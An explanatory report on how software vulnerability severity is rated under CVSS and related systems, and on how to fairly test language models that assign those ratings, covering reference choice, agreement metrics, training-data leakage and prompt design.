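# How reliably language models rate software vulnerabilities and report security risk

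## How vulnerability severity is rated, and why models now do it

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's owner did not intend, such as read private files or run commands on someone else's machine. Large organizations learn of new flaws in their software every day and cannot fix them all at once, so someone has to judge which are serious enough to fix first. Human analysts made that judgment for most of the past two decades, but language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, have begun to make it too. How far to trust their ratings depends first on what a rating is supposed to measure.

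### Who rates a flaw, and what the rating covers

The public history of a flaw usually begins with a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record, which gives it a unique identifier and a short description. CVE-2017-0144, for example, is the Windows flaw that the WannaCry worm used in 2017. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains the CVE Program for its sponsor, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CVE Numbering Authorities, which include software vendors, issue the identifiers. The program counted more than 500 of these authorities in *CVE Announce* (2026). Vendors, maintainers and agencies also publish advisories, which describe a flaw and how users should respond to it.

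Several parties may rate the same flaw. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found in *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) that by August 2025 nearly 80 percent of CVE Program participants included a severity score with their submissions. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes in each new record within about an hour. Contracted analysts then "enrich" the record by scoring the flaw's severity, classifying the type of programming error, listing the affected products in machine-readable form, and collecting references. Since May 2024 CISA has run its own program, Vulnrichment, which overlaps with most of this work. The NVD is free and feeds directly into security tools, and about 300,000 users used it in the month before April 7, 2026. Most studies of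 language models use its analysts' scores as their answer key.

A severity score describes how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage would follow. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is or the risk to a particular organization, which depends on what the organization runs, where, and behind what defenses. A flaw with the highest severity score poses no risk to a company that doesn't use the product. If attackers are already targeting a medium-severity flaw in a hospital's patient portal, the hospital may need to fix it immediately.

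### From eight judgments to one number

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). In version 3.1, released in 2019, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw. A formula gives each answer a fixed number and combines the numbers into a "base score" from 0 to 10.

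| Judgment | What the analyst decides | Possible answers and their constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; Low 0.62; High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 for Low and High if scope is changed) |
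| User interaction | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary into other components | Unchanged; Changed (this selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality | How much information the attacker can read | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Availability | How far the attacker can shut the system down | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

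The answers are less obvious than they look in the table, so FIRST gives analysts rules for the doubtful cases. Analysts must assume that the attacker already knows the target well, so needing inside knowledge never makes an attack "complex". If a flaw works only in a certain configuration, they score it as though the software had that configuration. An attack that works only from inside a company's own network still counts as Network. Analysts also score only what the attacker gains, so a flaw that lets someone change a file they could already read is scored as affecting integrity but not confidentiality. A person or model that reads the terms in their everyday sense will get some of these cases wrong.

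Analysts record the eight answers as a vector, a line of abbreviations. Take a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the network, with low complexity, no privileges and no action by any user, with unchanged scope and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its vector, one of the four most common in the NVD, opens with AV:N/AC:L (attack vector network, attack complexity low) and gives the other six answers in the same style. The calculation begins with the three impact constants:

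Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 1 − 0.0852 = 0.9148

With unchanged scope, the formula multiplies this by 6.42:

Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873

The other four constants give the ease of attack:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The base score is the sum of the two, with a ceiling of 10, rounded up to one decimal place:

Base score = 5.873 + 3.887 = 9.760, which rounds up to **9.8**

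Scores always round up, so 8.71 becomes 8.8. If the impact is zero, the score is zero. For a flaw with changed scope, impact equals 7.52 × (sub-score − 0.029) − 3.25 × (sub-score − 0.02)¹⁵, and the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08 before applying the ceiling.

FIRST also attaches labels to ranges of the score: Low from 0.1 to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0 up. These severity tiers are what many managers see, and a single judgment can move a flaw from one to another. Here is the same flaw with one answer changed at a time:

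| Change to the 9.8 flaw | New score | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Scope changed | 10.0 | Critical |
| No impact on availability | 9.1 | Critical |
| Low privileges required | 8.8 | High |
| User interaction required | 8.8 | High |
| Local attack instead of network | 8.4 | High |
| High attack complexity | 8.1 | High |
| High privileges required | 7.2 | High |
| Physical access required | 6.8 | Medium |

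Two of the rows have a score of 8.8 for different reasons. There are 2,592 possible vectors but at most 101 possible scores, so two raters can disagree about a flaw and still give it the same score, and a study that compares only scores will miss the disagreement.

The constants look arbitrary, and FIRST gives no reason for their particular values. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes their origin. In 2014 and 2015 the committee that maintains CVSS wrote vectors for a set of real flaws, assigned each a severity level by expert opinion, and hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced those levels, but no equation did so exactly. To measure how far the official scores depart from expert judgment, Mell and colleagues had twelve of the committee's experts compare vectors in pairs and say which was worse.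 The 66 vectors they used cover 90 percent of the flaws in the NVD. The official scores differed from the nearest set of scores that fitted the experts' combined ranking by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

So the equation adds little error of its own, and when a published score is badly off, the error more likely comes from one of the eight judgments. But the twelve experts helped maintain the system. Their agreement with the equation is evidence that it captures their opinion, which is weaker than evidence that it tracks the harm attackers do.

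By design, the base score describes a reasonable worst case across all the places where the software might run, and FIRST advises users to adjust it. "Temporal" judgments account for the state of exploit code, the availability of a fix and the confidence in the report, but their effect is small. If nobody has written exploit code for the 9.8 flaw, the vendor has issued an official patch, and the report is doubtful, the multipliers are 0.91, 0.95 and 0.92, and the score falls only to 7.8, which is still High.

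"Environmental" judgments let an organization adjust the score for its own circumstances, and they can change it more. If the vulnerable service runs with reduced privileges, so that all three impacts drop to Low, the 9.8 becomes 7.3. But only the organization can make that adjustment, and the published score is normally just the base score.

Version 4.0, from 2023, revises much of this. It drops the scope judgment and has raters score harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems separately. It also adds a judgment about conditions that must hold in the target, and replaces the equation with a lookup over ranked groups of vectors. If nobody has supplied information about threats or the local environment, the calculation uses the values that give the highest severity (FIRST, 2023). New "supplemental" fields add information without changing the score. The same flaw can therefore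 correctly receive different scores under 3.1 and 4.0, so a fair test of a model has to hold the version fixed.

### What SSVC, EPSS and the KEV catalog add

Attackers target very few flaws. The security company VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4 percent and finds it stable, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). A team that patches strictly in order of CVSS score will spend most of its time on flaws that are never attacked, and three other tools exist largely for that reason.

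The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, is a statistical model that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. If the estimates are accurate, about 20 of every 1,000 flaws with an EPSS value of 0.02 should be exploited in that time. EPSS doesn't account for how severe the attack would be or whether a particular organization runs the software.

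CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers have already used. US federal civilian agencies must fix a listed flaw within two weeks, according to the Office of Inspector General. A listing is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but absence from the catalog is much weaker evidence that a flaw is safe, since attacks can go unnoticed and new flaws have had little time to attract any.

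Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. In CISA's version, the analyst answers questions about whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control a successful attack gives, and how much the organization's mission and the public's well-being depend on the affected system. The answers lead to one of four actions: Track (fix it on the normal schedule), Track* (the same, but watch it closely), Attend (fix it sooner than normal) or Act (fix it as soon as possible, with senior managers involved). CISA publishes SSVC information through Vulnrichment, but no central database can complete the assessment, because the answers about mission differ between a bank and a water utility.

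These tools can rank the same two flaws differently without any of them being wrong. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8, an EPSS value of 0.01 and no entry in the KEV catalog is more severe than a flaw with a score of 7.5 that appears in the catalog, but most teams that run both products should fix the 7.5 first. A language model's rating of "high" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows which of these measures it refers to.

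### How human rating fell behind

Until early 2024 the NVD's analysts generally kept up with new records. Enrichment then nearly stopped, because the contract that supplied the analysts lapsed in February 2024 and CISA, which had covered about half of the database's budget in fiscal year 2023, did not renew its funding. The contract's renewal was reserved for small businesses, and the firm that held it became ineligible when a larger company bought it in January 2021. The Office of Inspector General found that NIST managers knew this by July 2022 but had no replacement in place when the contract lapsed.

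NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The inspectors calculated that this would require processing about 6,200 records a month. NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and even a fully trained team working on nothing else would have managed about 5,300. The backlog grew from roughly 13,000 at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. Of 226 urgent flaws that entered the KEV catalog before NIST had analyzed them, 34 percent were not enriched within one weekday, the inspectors' threshold for timely enrichment.

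Mismanagement only partly explains why NIST fell further behind. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025.

On April 15, 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyze every vulnerability record. It now analyzes only those that meet its priority criteria, which favor flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact. The rest still appear in the database, labeled "Lowest Priority", and anyone can email NIST to request analysis of one, though NIST may not do it. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter had supplied one, and it moved the whole backlog from before March 1, 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," as quoted in Infosecurity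 Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

The inspectors had recommended scoring less, partly because scores vary so much with the scorer. Their own specialists produced matching vectors only 12 percent of the time. The drawback of scoring less is that many flaws published since April have only one public score, from either the vendor whose product is at fault or CISA.

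The number of CVE records has meanwhile exceeded forecasts. The inspectors projected in May that 2026 would bring more than 60,000, and in June FIRST expected about 66,000, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). VulnCheck counted 100,222 by November 13. Cornelißen reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, by Google's count.

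The growth also includes serious bugs. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 flaws rated High or Critical from major software makers and projects in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared.

Software now finds vulnerabilities faster than people can rate them, and much of the increase in reports comes from AI-assisted searching. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to such searching, mostly by many separate researchers and companies. Greater interest in looking for bugs probably explains some of the increase as well.

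### Where models enter

NIST is also looking to AI for help. On August 12, 2026, it published a request for information with 30 questions on modernizing the NVD, with answers due by October 13 (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). According to TechInformed, NIST asked which parts of the work AI could take over and which should stay under human review. *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (ANSI, 2026) notes that NIST also asked whether existing severity scoring systems are good enough when AI does part of the work.

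By then NIST was already building V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help enrich records. In NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future*, Booth and his colleague Jon Boyens say they hope it will eventually provide a foundation for evaluating vulnerability information. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a public webinar for September 17 on the AI agent workflow that NIST was developing for the database, with early results on the agenda.

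The most direct use of a language model in this field is part of enriching a record. The model reads a published description and returns the CVSS judgments, as an NVD analyst would. Ordinary code can then calculate the score. The judgments are difficult because the description may be only two sentences long and omit whether the attacker needs an account, yet version 3.1 requires answers to all eight questions.

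Security teams also use models to sort advisories by urgency. The model produces either an order in which to handle them or an SSVC action for each. To do this, it needs the description of the flaw, current evidence of exploitation, and some knowledge of the organization's systems. A model that gets every CVSS judgment right can still rank the wrong advisory first.

The third use came with AI-driven bug hunting, in which a model rates flaws it has found itself. Epoch AI (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that Project Glasswing, its program for finding flaws with AI, has identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 CVE records to Anthropic by November 9. Some of the gap must reflect flaws still awaiting a fix or an announcement, and some records may credit other finders. But most of the 10,000 probably have no public description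 to check or independent score to compare. If the same model finds and rates a flaw, a mistake about what an attacker could do with it will carry over into the severity rating.

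## Deciding what a model's rating should be compared with

A severity rating can only be judged against some reference, which for most flaws is a person's opinion. If a second competent analyst would have disagreed with the first, a mismatch between a model and the first analyst is weak evidence against the model. So it helps to know how often analysts agree with each other, and how often the same analyst gives a flaw the same rating twice.

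### How far human raters agree

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and had done so for six and a half years on average. In the winter of 2020–21, each participant rated four security issues under version 3.1 from descriptions a few sentences long. The researchers randomly gave 97 people one set of four issues and the other 99 a different set. Six of the eight issues were ordinary vulnerabilities. The other two were "security deficiencies", such as a web server that discloses its version number, which make an attack easier but do no damage by themselves.

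The researchers focused on three judgments that experienced raters had said were difficult: attack vector, user interaction and scope. They took the correct answers from similar cases in FIRST's published scoring examples. Two of the flaws involve cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In the "reflected" kind, the victim must click the attacker's link, while in the "stored" kind, the code runs for anyone who opens the page.

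| Flaw | Judgment | Raters' commonest answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome, malicious PDF | Attack vector | Network, about 70% | Network |
| Adobe Acrobat, malicious PDF | Attack vector | Local, about 60% | Local |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User interaction | Required, 76% | Required |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User interaction | Required, 58% | Required |
| Both cross-site scripting flaws | Scope | Unchanged, about 60% | Changed |
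| SQL injection, Chrome, Acrobat | Scope | Unchanged, about 60% | Unchanged |

About 60 percent of raters chose "unchanged" for scope regardless of the flaw, which suggests that many of them were not applying the definition. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." On the two cross-site scripting flaws, the majority was wrong according to FIRST's guidance. Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on correctness, but consulting the documentation did, and about 30 percent of the participants had never read it.

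Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same issues again. The much-repeated figure that 68 percent gave a different severity is the share of people who changed at least one of their two ratings. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43 percent) moved to a different tier. The two figures are consistent, because if each rating has a 43 percent chance of changing, the chance that at least one of two changes is 1 − 0.57² = 0.68. Twenty-seven of the changes went up and 24 went down, so the raters had not become stricter or more relaxed as a group, and the changes look like noise.

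That 43 percent probably overstates how unstable ratings are in daily work, because Wunder and colleagues deliberately repeated the flaws that had divided people most in the first round. (The two deficiencies don't explain the figure, since the two ordinary vulnerabilities changed tier at nearly the same rate, in 25 of 59 cases.) Participants also worked alone, whereas more than half said that colleagues always or often review their scores. But a language model usually gets the same short description and no review by a colleague, so the survey's conditions are close to those of most model tests.

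Wunder and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment by Allodi and colleagues in which 73 students and professionals rated 30 flaws. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but even the more accurate groups produced a broad range of scores. Allodi's team left out scope because the designers of CVSS could not agree on it.

Some of this disagreement starts with the descriptions. *High Accuracy, Low Understanding* (Airey, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Otago, combined tests of text-classification models with a user study. Each participant would read ten descriptions, judge how well the text justified a CVSS value already assigned to it, and mark the words that supported or contradicted that value, according to the study's information sheet, *Evaluating the Interpretability and Clarity of CVE Descriptions for CVSS Scoring* (University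 of Otago, 2025). The plan was to recruit 150 to 300 participants, and anyone with some technical background could take part. Airey found that people were uncertain in much the same way as the models, and concluded that disagreement often comes from descriptions that leave too much out. The study tests whether the published text contains enough information to support the published rating, and a model working from text alone depends on that information. It doesn't measure how accurate professional analysts are, because participants saw the assigned value first and didn't need to be experts.

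In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026), a model scored CVE-2024-0008 at 9.8, while the NVD scored it at 8.8. The NVD's score is lower because exploiting the vulnerability requires action by a user, which the description doesn't mention. The model answered that no user interaction was needed, but got the other seven judgments that make up the score right. An NVD analyst can find the missing fact in the vendor's advisory, but a model that has only the description can't.

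The organizations that publish ratings disagree too. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, collected 44,180 CVE records that both the NVD and a CVE Numbering Authority had rated under CVSS version 3.1. For 194 of the 266 authorities, or 73 percent, the median record differed from the NVD's on at least one of the eight judgments. For VulDB, one of the largest authorities, the median record differed on three. The share of authorities falls to 48 percent if a missing NVD score is treated as agreement with the vendor, as many people who download the data do, but this hides disagreement that nobody measured. Most of the differences were in attack complexity, user interaction and the impact judgments.

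### What each reference can show

The NVD's ratings are the usual choice because there are so many of them in one format. They are useful for testing whether a model could do the NVD's job, but less suited to showing whether a rating is correct. They have also become scarcer since NIST narrowed its coverage in April 2026. It now prioritizes flaws in the KEV catalog, in software the US federal government uses, and in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. NIST also now reanalyzes a flaw only when it knows that a change to the flaw's record materially affects the ratings. A test that relies on NVD ratings of new flaws therefore covers an unusual selection of them.

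A vendor or maintainer knows the code and may have facts missing from the public description, so it may well be right when it disagrees with the NVD. Zhang and colleagues asked the NVD and several numbering authorities about the disagreements they found, and concluded that some were human errors and others were legitimate. But a vendor also has a stake in how secure its product looks, and the frequency and direction of disagreement varied with the type of organization.

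A single vendor's ratings can also be inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues found two Microsoft records with identical descriptions but four different vectors between them, with severity ranging from Medium to Critical. If the underlying flaws differ, those ratings may all be defensible, but no model that reads only the description could reproduce them. The same study found that accuracy could fall by 40 percent when a model trained on one organization's ratings had to predict another's. Such a model partly learns how one organization assigns ratings.

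*Narratives Mislead* (2026) uses as its reference the vector agreed during triage in bug-bounty programs, which pay outside researchers to report flaws. The people who set the vector have the full report, not just two sentences, but they may also have money at stake, since rewards commonly rise with severity.

A panel of experts who rate the same flaws independently costs more than a single published rating, but it shows which flaws are contested. A model that disagrees with a unanimous panel has probably made a mistake, while one that sides with three experts out of seven may not have. The panel's majority can still be wrong, as the scope answers above show. Its members should also rate without help from the model under test. *Tool Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* describes a controlled survey in which 389 people recruited online scored flaws with or without software that highlighted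 keywords. The software did not consistently make them more accurate, though it could make them more confident. Most analysts know more than online recruits, but this result is a reason not to assume that a confident panel is accurate.

Later exploitation is the only one of the four references that isn't an opinion. It is the right test for a forecast such as EPSS and a useful one for triage, but a poor test of severity, because attackers ignore many severe flaws. It misses attacks that go unnoticed and flaws that people patched after a prompt warning, before anyone could exploit them. Attackers also exploit so few flaws that a model that always predicted "not exploited" would be right about 98.6 percent of the time, based on VulnCheck's estimate.

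### Measuring agreement and error

That last figure is an example of why a single percentage can mislead. Suppose a model rates 100 flaws that have reference ratings. In this invented example, the rows are the reference tiers and the columns are the model's.

| Reference | Model: Low | Model: Medium | Model: High | Model: Critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 38 | 10 | 1 | 50 |
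| High | 0 | 4 | 19 | 7 | 30 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 2 | 45 | 33 | 20 | 100 |

The model matches the reference on 1 + 38 + 19 + 12 = 70 flaws, so its accuracy is 70 percent. A program that answered "Medium" every time would get 50 percent. The other measures are largely ways of giving such a program a low score.

| Measure | The model | Always "Medium" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
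| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 25% |
| Class-balanced F1 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.63 | 0 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.73 | 0 |

Comparing a model's accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer matters in real tests. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had six language models judge more than 31,000 flaws. GPT-5 was the best of them at attack complexity and was right 84.7 percent of the time, but always answering "low" would have scored 83.9 percent. GPT-5 showed much more skill on privileges required, even though its accuracy was lower at 71.6 percent, because always giving the most common answer would have scored only 49.5 percent.

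Balanced accuracy takes the share of correct answers in each reference tier and averages the four results, so five Low flaws count as much as 50 Medium ones. Airey found that it revealed systematic weaknesses on rare answers that ordinary accuracy had hidden. F1 also penalizes false alarms. A tier's F1 is twice the number of matches, divided by the sum of the number of flaws the reference puts in that tier and the number the model puts there. For Critical that gives 2 × 12 / (15 + 20) = 0.69, and for Low 2 × 1 / (5 + 2) = 0.29. Averaging the four tiers' scores gives a class-balanced, or "macro", F1 of 0.59. The best system that Dixit and colleagues tested had 69.9 percent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 55.7 percent, mostly because it recognized few Low flaws.

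Cohen's kappa asks how much of the agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If the model kept its totals but assigned its ratings at random, it would still match the reference on some flaws:

Chance agreement = (5 × 2 + 50 × 45 + 30 × 33 + 15 × 20) / 100² = 0.355

Kappa = (0.70 − 0.355) / (1 − 0.355) = 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Plain kappa counts all mismatches equally, though rating a Low flaw Critical is worse than rating it Medium. Weighted kappa penalizes larger mismatches more. With linear weights, the penalty is 1 for a miss by one tier and 2 for a miss by two. The model missed by one tier 28 times and by two tiers twice, for a total penalty of 32. Random assignment would average 86.1, so weighted kappa is 1 − 32/86.1 = 0.63. Quadratic weights square the distances, which raises the result to 0.73.

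So the same table gives 0.53, 0.63 or 0.73, and a reported kappa means little unless the study states its weights. A similar problem affects Finn's coefficient, a related statistic used by Wunder and colleagues. It was 0.75 for a flaw whose raters split roughly 60 to 30 between Network and Adjacent, but 0.33 for one whose raters split 70 to 30 between Network and Local. The difference arose largely because Adjacent is one step from Network on the scale and Local is two.

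When a study has scores as well as tiers, it can report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's score and the reference, and the signed error, which keeps the plus and minus signs. Here are two invented models that rate the same four flaws:

| Reference score | Model A | Error | Model B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 9.8 | +1.0 | 9.8 | +1.0 |
| 7.5 | 8.8 | +1.3 | 6.5 | −1.0 |
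| 6.5 | 7.5 | +1.0 | 7.5 | +1.0 |
| 5.4 | 6.1 | +0.7 | 4.4 | −1.0 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | **1.0** | | **1.0** |
| **Signed error** | | **+1.0** | | **0.0** |

Both are off by a point on average. Model A over-rates everything, which a user could partly correct by subtracting a point, while Model B's errors have no pattern to correct. A model can make large errors in both directions and still have a signed error near zero, so the signed error should be reported with the absolute error. Half the sum of the two is the part of the average absolute error due to over-rating, and the rest is due to under-rating. Dixit and colleagues report an absolute error of 0.85 and a signed error of +0.33 for their best model, so over-rating contributed 0.59, or about 70 percent of the total, and under-rating contributed 0.26.

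*Narratives Mislead* also treats a miss by two or more tiers as a "high-risk misclassification", and it recalculates each score from the model's own vector. If the recalculated score differs from the one the model gave, the model has made an arithmetic error, separate from any error about the flaw.

Calibration applies only when a model also states how likely it is to be right. To measure it, a tester groups the ratings by stated confidence and checks how many in each group matched the reference. If the invented model had attached a confidence to each of its 100 ratings, the result might look like this:

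| Stated confidence | Ratings | Matches | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 10 points too high |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points too high |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points too low |

Weighting the gaps between confidence and accuracy by the number of ratings and ignoring their direction gives an expected calibration error of 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 8 points. Average confidence (74 percent) is only 4 points above average accuracy (70 percent) because some of the gaps cancel. A rating still counts as right here if it matches the reference, so a well-calibrated model's confidence equals how often it agrees with, say, the NVD.

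### How a test can flatter a model

All of these measures depend on the model working out its answers, but it may have seen them before. The CVE identifier is the most obvious cue that could help it recall them. Jafarikhah and colleagues gave models extra information about 1,000 flaws from 2024. Adding the affected products or the type of weakness changed little, but adding the identifier greatly increased accuracy. The researchers call this increase misleading because the models were retrieving published vectors instead of inferring them. They left identifiers out of their main test.

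That only partly solves the problem. A published description is often distinctive enough to identify the flaw, and the flaws in the study dated from 2019 to 2024, before several of the models came out in 2025. Jafarikhah and colleagues accept that they can't rule out some exposure. They point out that the models did worse when descriptions lacked important details. This is a fair argument that recall doesn't explain all of the accuracy, but it doesn't show how much recall does explain.

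Models trained specially for the task may be tested on descriptions very similar to the ones they were trained on. Vendors reuse wording, so nearly the same description may appear for several packages, weeks or months apart. If a researcher shuffles all the records and holds out a random fifth for testing, many of the test items will have a near-duplicate in the training set, often with the same rating. In *VLAI*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025) report severity accuracy above 82 percent on a random split. Dixit and colleagues trained only on records from 2022 and 2023, tested on 36,325 from 2024, and got 69.9 percent. They warn that the two figures aren't comparable. Near-duplicates may account for some of the difference, but the VLAI model was also trained on more than 600,000 records and is of a different kind.

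Dixit and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much splitting the data by date lowers a model's score. Their model's macro-F1 peaked at 62.1 percent on held-out records from the training years and was 55.7 percent on the 2024 records. The first figure comes from only 1,000 records and from the best of several saved versions of the model, so some of the gap is due to chance and selection.

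A split by date works because a model can't have memorized a rating that hadn't been published when it was trained. For a model trained from scratch, the tester picks a day, trains on everything before it and tests on everything after. With a general-purpose language model, the tester doesn't control the training data, so the test should use only flaws published after the model's training cutoff, with web search switched off. Running the same test on older flaws also helps, because a sharp drop in accuracy after the cutoff suggests that the model was recalling the older ratings. This holds only if a simple baseline doesn't drop in the same way, since the mix of flaws also changes from year to year.

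New flaws are therefore the cleanest test material, but their NVD ratings are now the hardest to get. Anyone who wants to test a late-2026 model properly will probably have to use vendor ratings, despite their variation, or pay for a panel.

### The ceiling that expert disagreement sets

Even a test without leakage has an upper limit on how well a model can score. Wunder's raters, for example, split about 60 to 40 on the scope judgment. If the reference is one of those raters chosen at random, the best any model can do is always give the majority answer, which matches the reference 60 percent of the time. A second human rater, also chosen at random, would match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The model would score eight points higher than the human only because it always gives the majority answer, and on the cross-site scripting flaws FIRST considers that answer wrong.

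The ceiling on a model's agreement with raters on one judgment is the share of raters who give the most common answer for each flaw, averaged over all the flaws. The ceiling for matching the complete vector is much lower. If 90 percent of raters gave the most common answer on each of the eight judgments, and their disagreements were independent, the ceiling for an exact match would be 0.9⁸, or 43 percent.

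A model can match a single organization's ratings more easily than a random expert's, because an organization has habits that the model can learn. Dixit and colleagues' small model matched the NVD's exact vector for 48.8 percent of flaws, while the Commerce Department inspectors' specialists matched it for 12 percent. The comparison is loose because the two samples differ. Still, the model trained for only two and a half hours on one computer chip, so it probably did better because it had seen some 40,000 examples of the NVD's ratings, not because it understands vulnerabilities better than the specialists do.

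The same problem affects the claim by Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, in *AI-Enabled Automated Common Vulnerability Scoring from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Descriptions*, that their models "significantly outperform human experts". The models had trained on 118,000 rated flaws. The experts came from an older survey by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 people each rated ten flaws and 38 percent of their ratings differed in severity from the NVD's. The comparison used the NVD's ratings as the correct answers, so it counted an expert as wrong whenever the expert disagreed with the NVD. The result therefore shows that the models were better at predicting the NVD's ratings, but it can't show that they were better at judging severity.

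All six models that Jafarikhah and colleagues tested differed from the reference rating for availability on the same 28.7 percent of flaws. The models may share a weakness, the descriptions may omit a fact needed to rate availability, or the reference may be wrong. The reference was the rating in the public CVE List, much of which comes from vendors, so the NVD's ratings for some of those flaws might have matched the models'.

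Agreement scores can't separate these explanations, but new evidence sometimes can. When the model and the reference differ on a flaw, a tester can give both answers to experts who have the source code or a working exploit, without saying which answer came from which. If the exploit succeeds without an account, then "privileges required: none" is correct whatever the NVD recorded, and a model that gave that answer was more accurate than the reference on that flaw. If the experts still disagree, neither answer is clearly right, and a fair test would accept both.

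## Scoring severity from a written description

After choosing a reference, the tester gives the model the published description of a flaw without its CVE identifier and asks for the eight CVSS judgments instead of a score. Ordinary code then calculates the score from the model's answers. How well this works depends on the model, the prompt, and how much the description leaves out.

### The procedure and the reasons for it

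Removing the identifier prevents a model from using it to recall a published rating, which would spoil a test. In daily use there is usually no rating to recall. If one exists, the team should look it up in the database, where it will be current, rather than rely on a model's memory.

Asking the model for judgments makes the result checkable. An analyst can compare "privileges required: none" with the vendor's advisory, but can't do much with a score of "9.8". *AutoCVSS* (Sanvito, Arriciati and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the eight judgments yield a score and a tier but can't be worked out from the score.

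Code does the arithmetic because language models can be bad at it. When Dixit and colleagues had a small model, with 3.8 billion parameters and no special training, produce both a vector and a score, the two matched in only 3.4 percent of cases. Calculating the score from the vector in code guarantees a match, and it raised the share of flaws placed in the right tier from 20.8 to 43.5 percent. But it also increased the average score error from 1.58 to 2.08 points, probably because the model's own scores stayed near the middle of the scale, where no error can be very large, while a vector with several wrong answers can produce a score far from the correct one.

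It's less clear whether the eight questions should go in one prompt or in eight separate ones. Sanvito and colleagues tried both on four models, without worked examples. The figures are the share of judgments that matched the NVD's, averaged over the eight questions.

| Model | One prompt for all eight | Eight separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 84.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 75.7% |
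| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 73.9% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 61.4% | 74.1% |

Only the single prompt had the models reason step by step, which could also explain the difference. But Marchiori, Donadel and Conti (2025), in *Can LLMs Classify CVEs?*, also found that using one query per judgment lowered accuracy. A plausible reason is that the judgments are related. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) cites earlier work showing strong associations between some of them, and Jafarikhah and colleagues measured a moderate to strong association between confidentiality and integrity. A flaw that lets an attacker run code usually damages both, and a model that answers each question separately can't use one answer to inform the other.

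One prompt with eight labeled answers is therefore a sensible default, though DeepSeek's result is a reason to test both one prompt and separate prompts on the model being used. Separate prompts make more sense when each judgment needs long rules or many examples.

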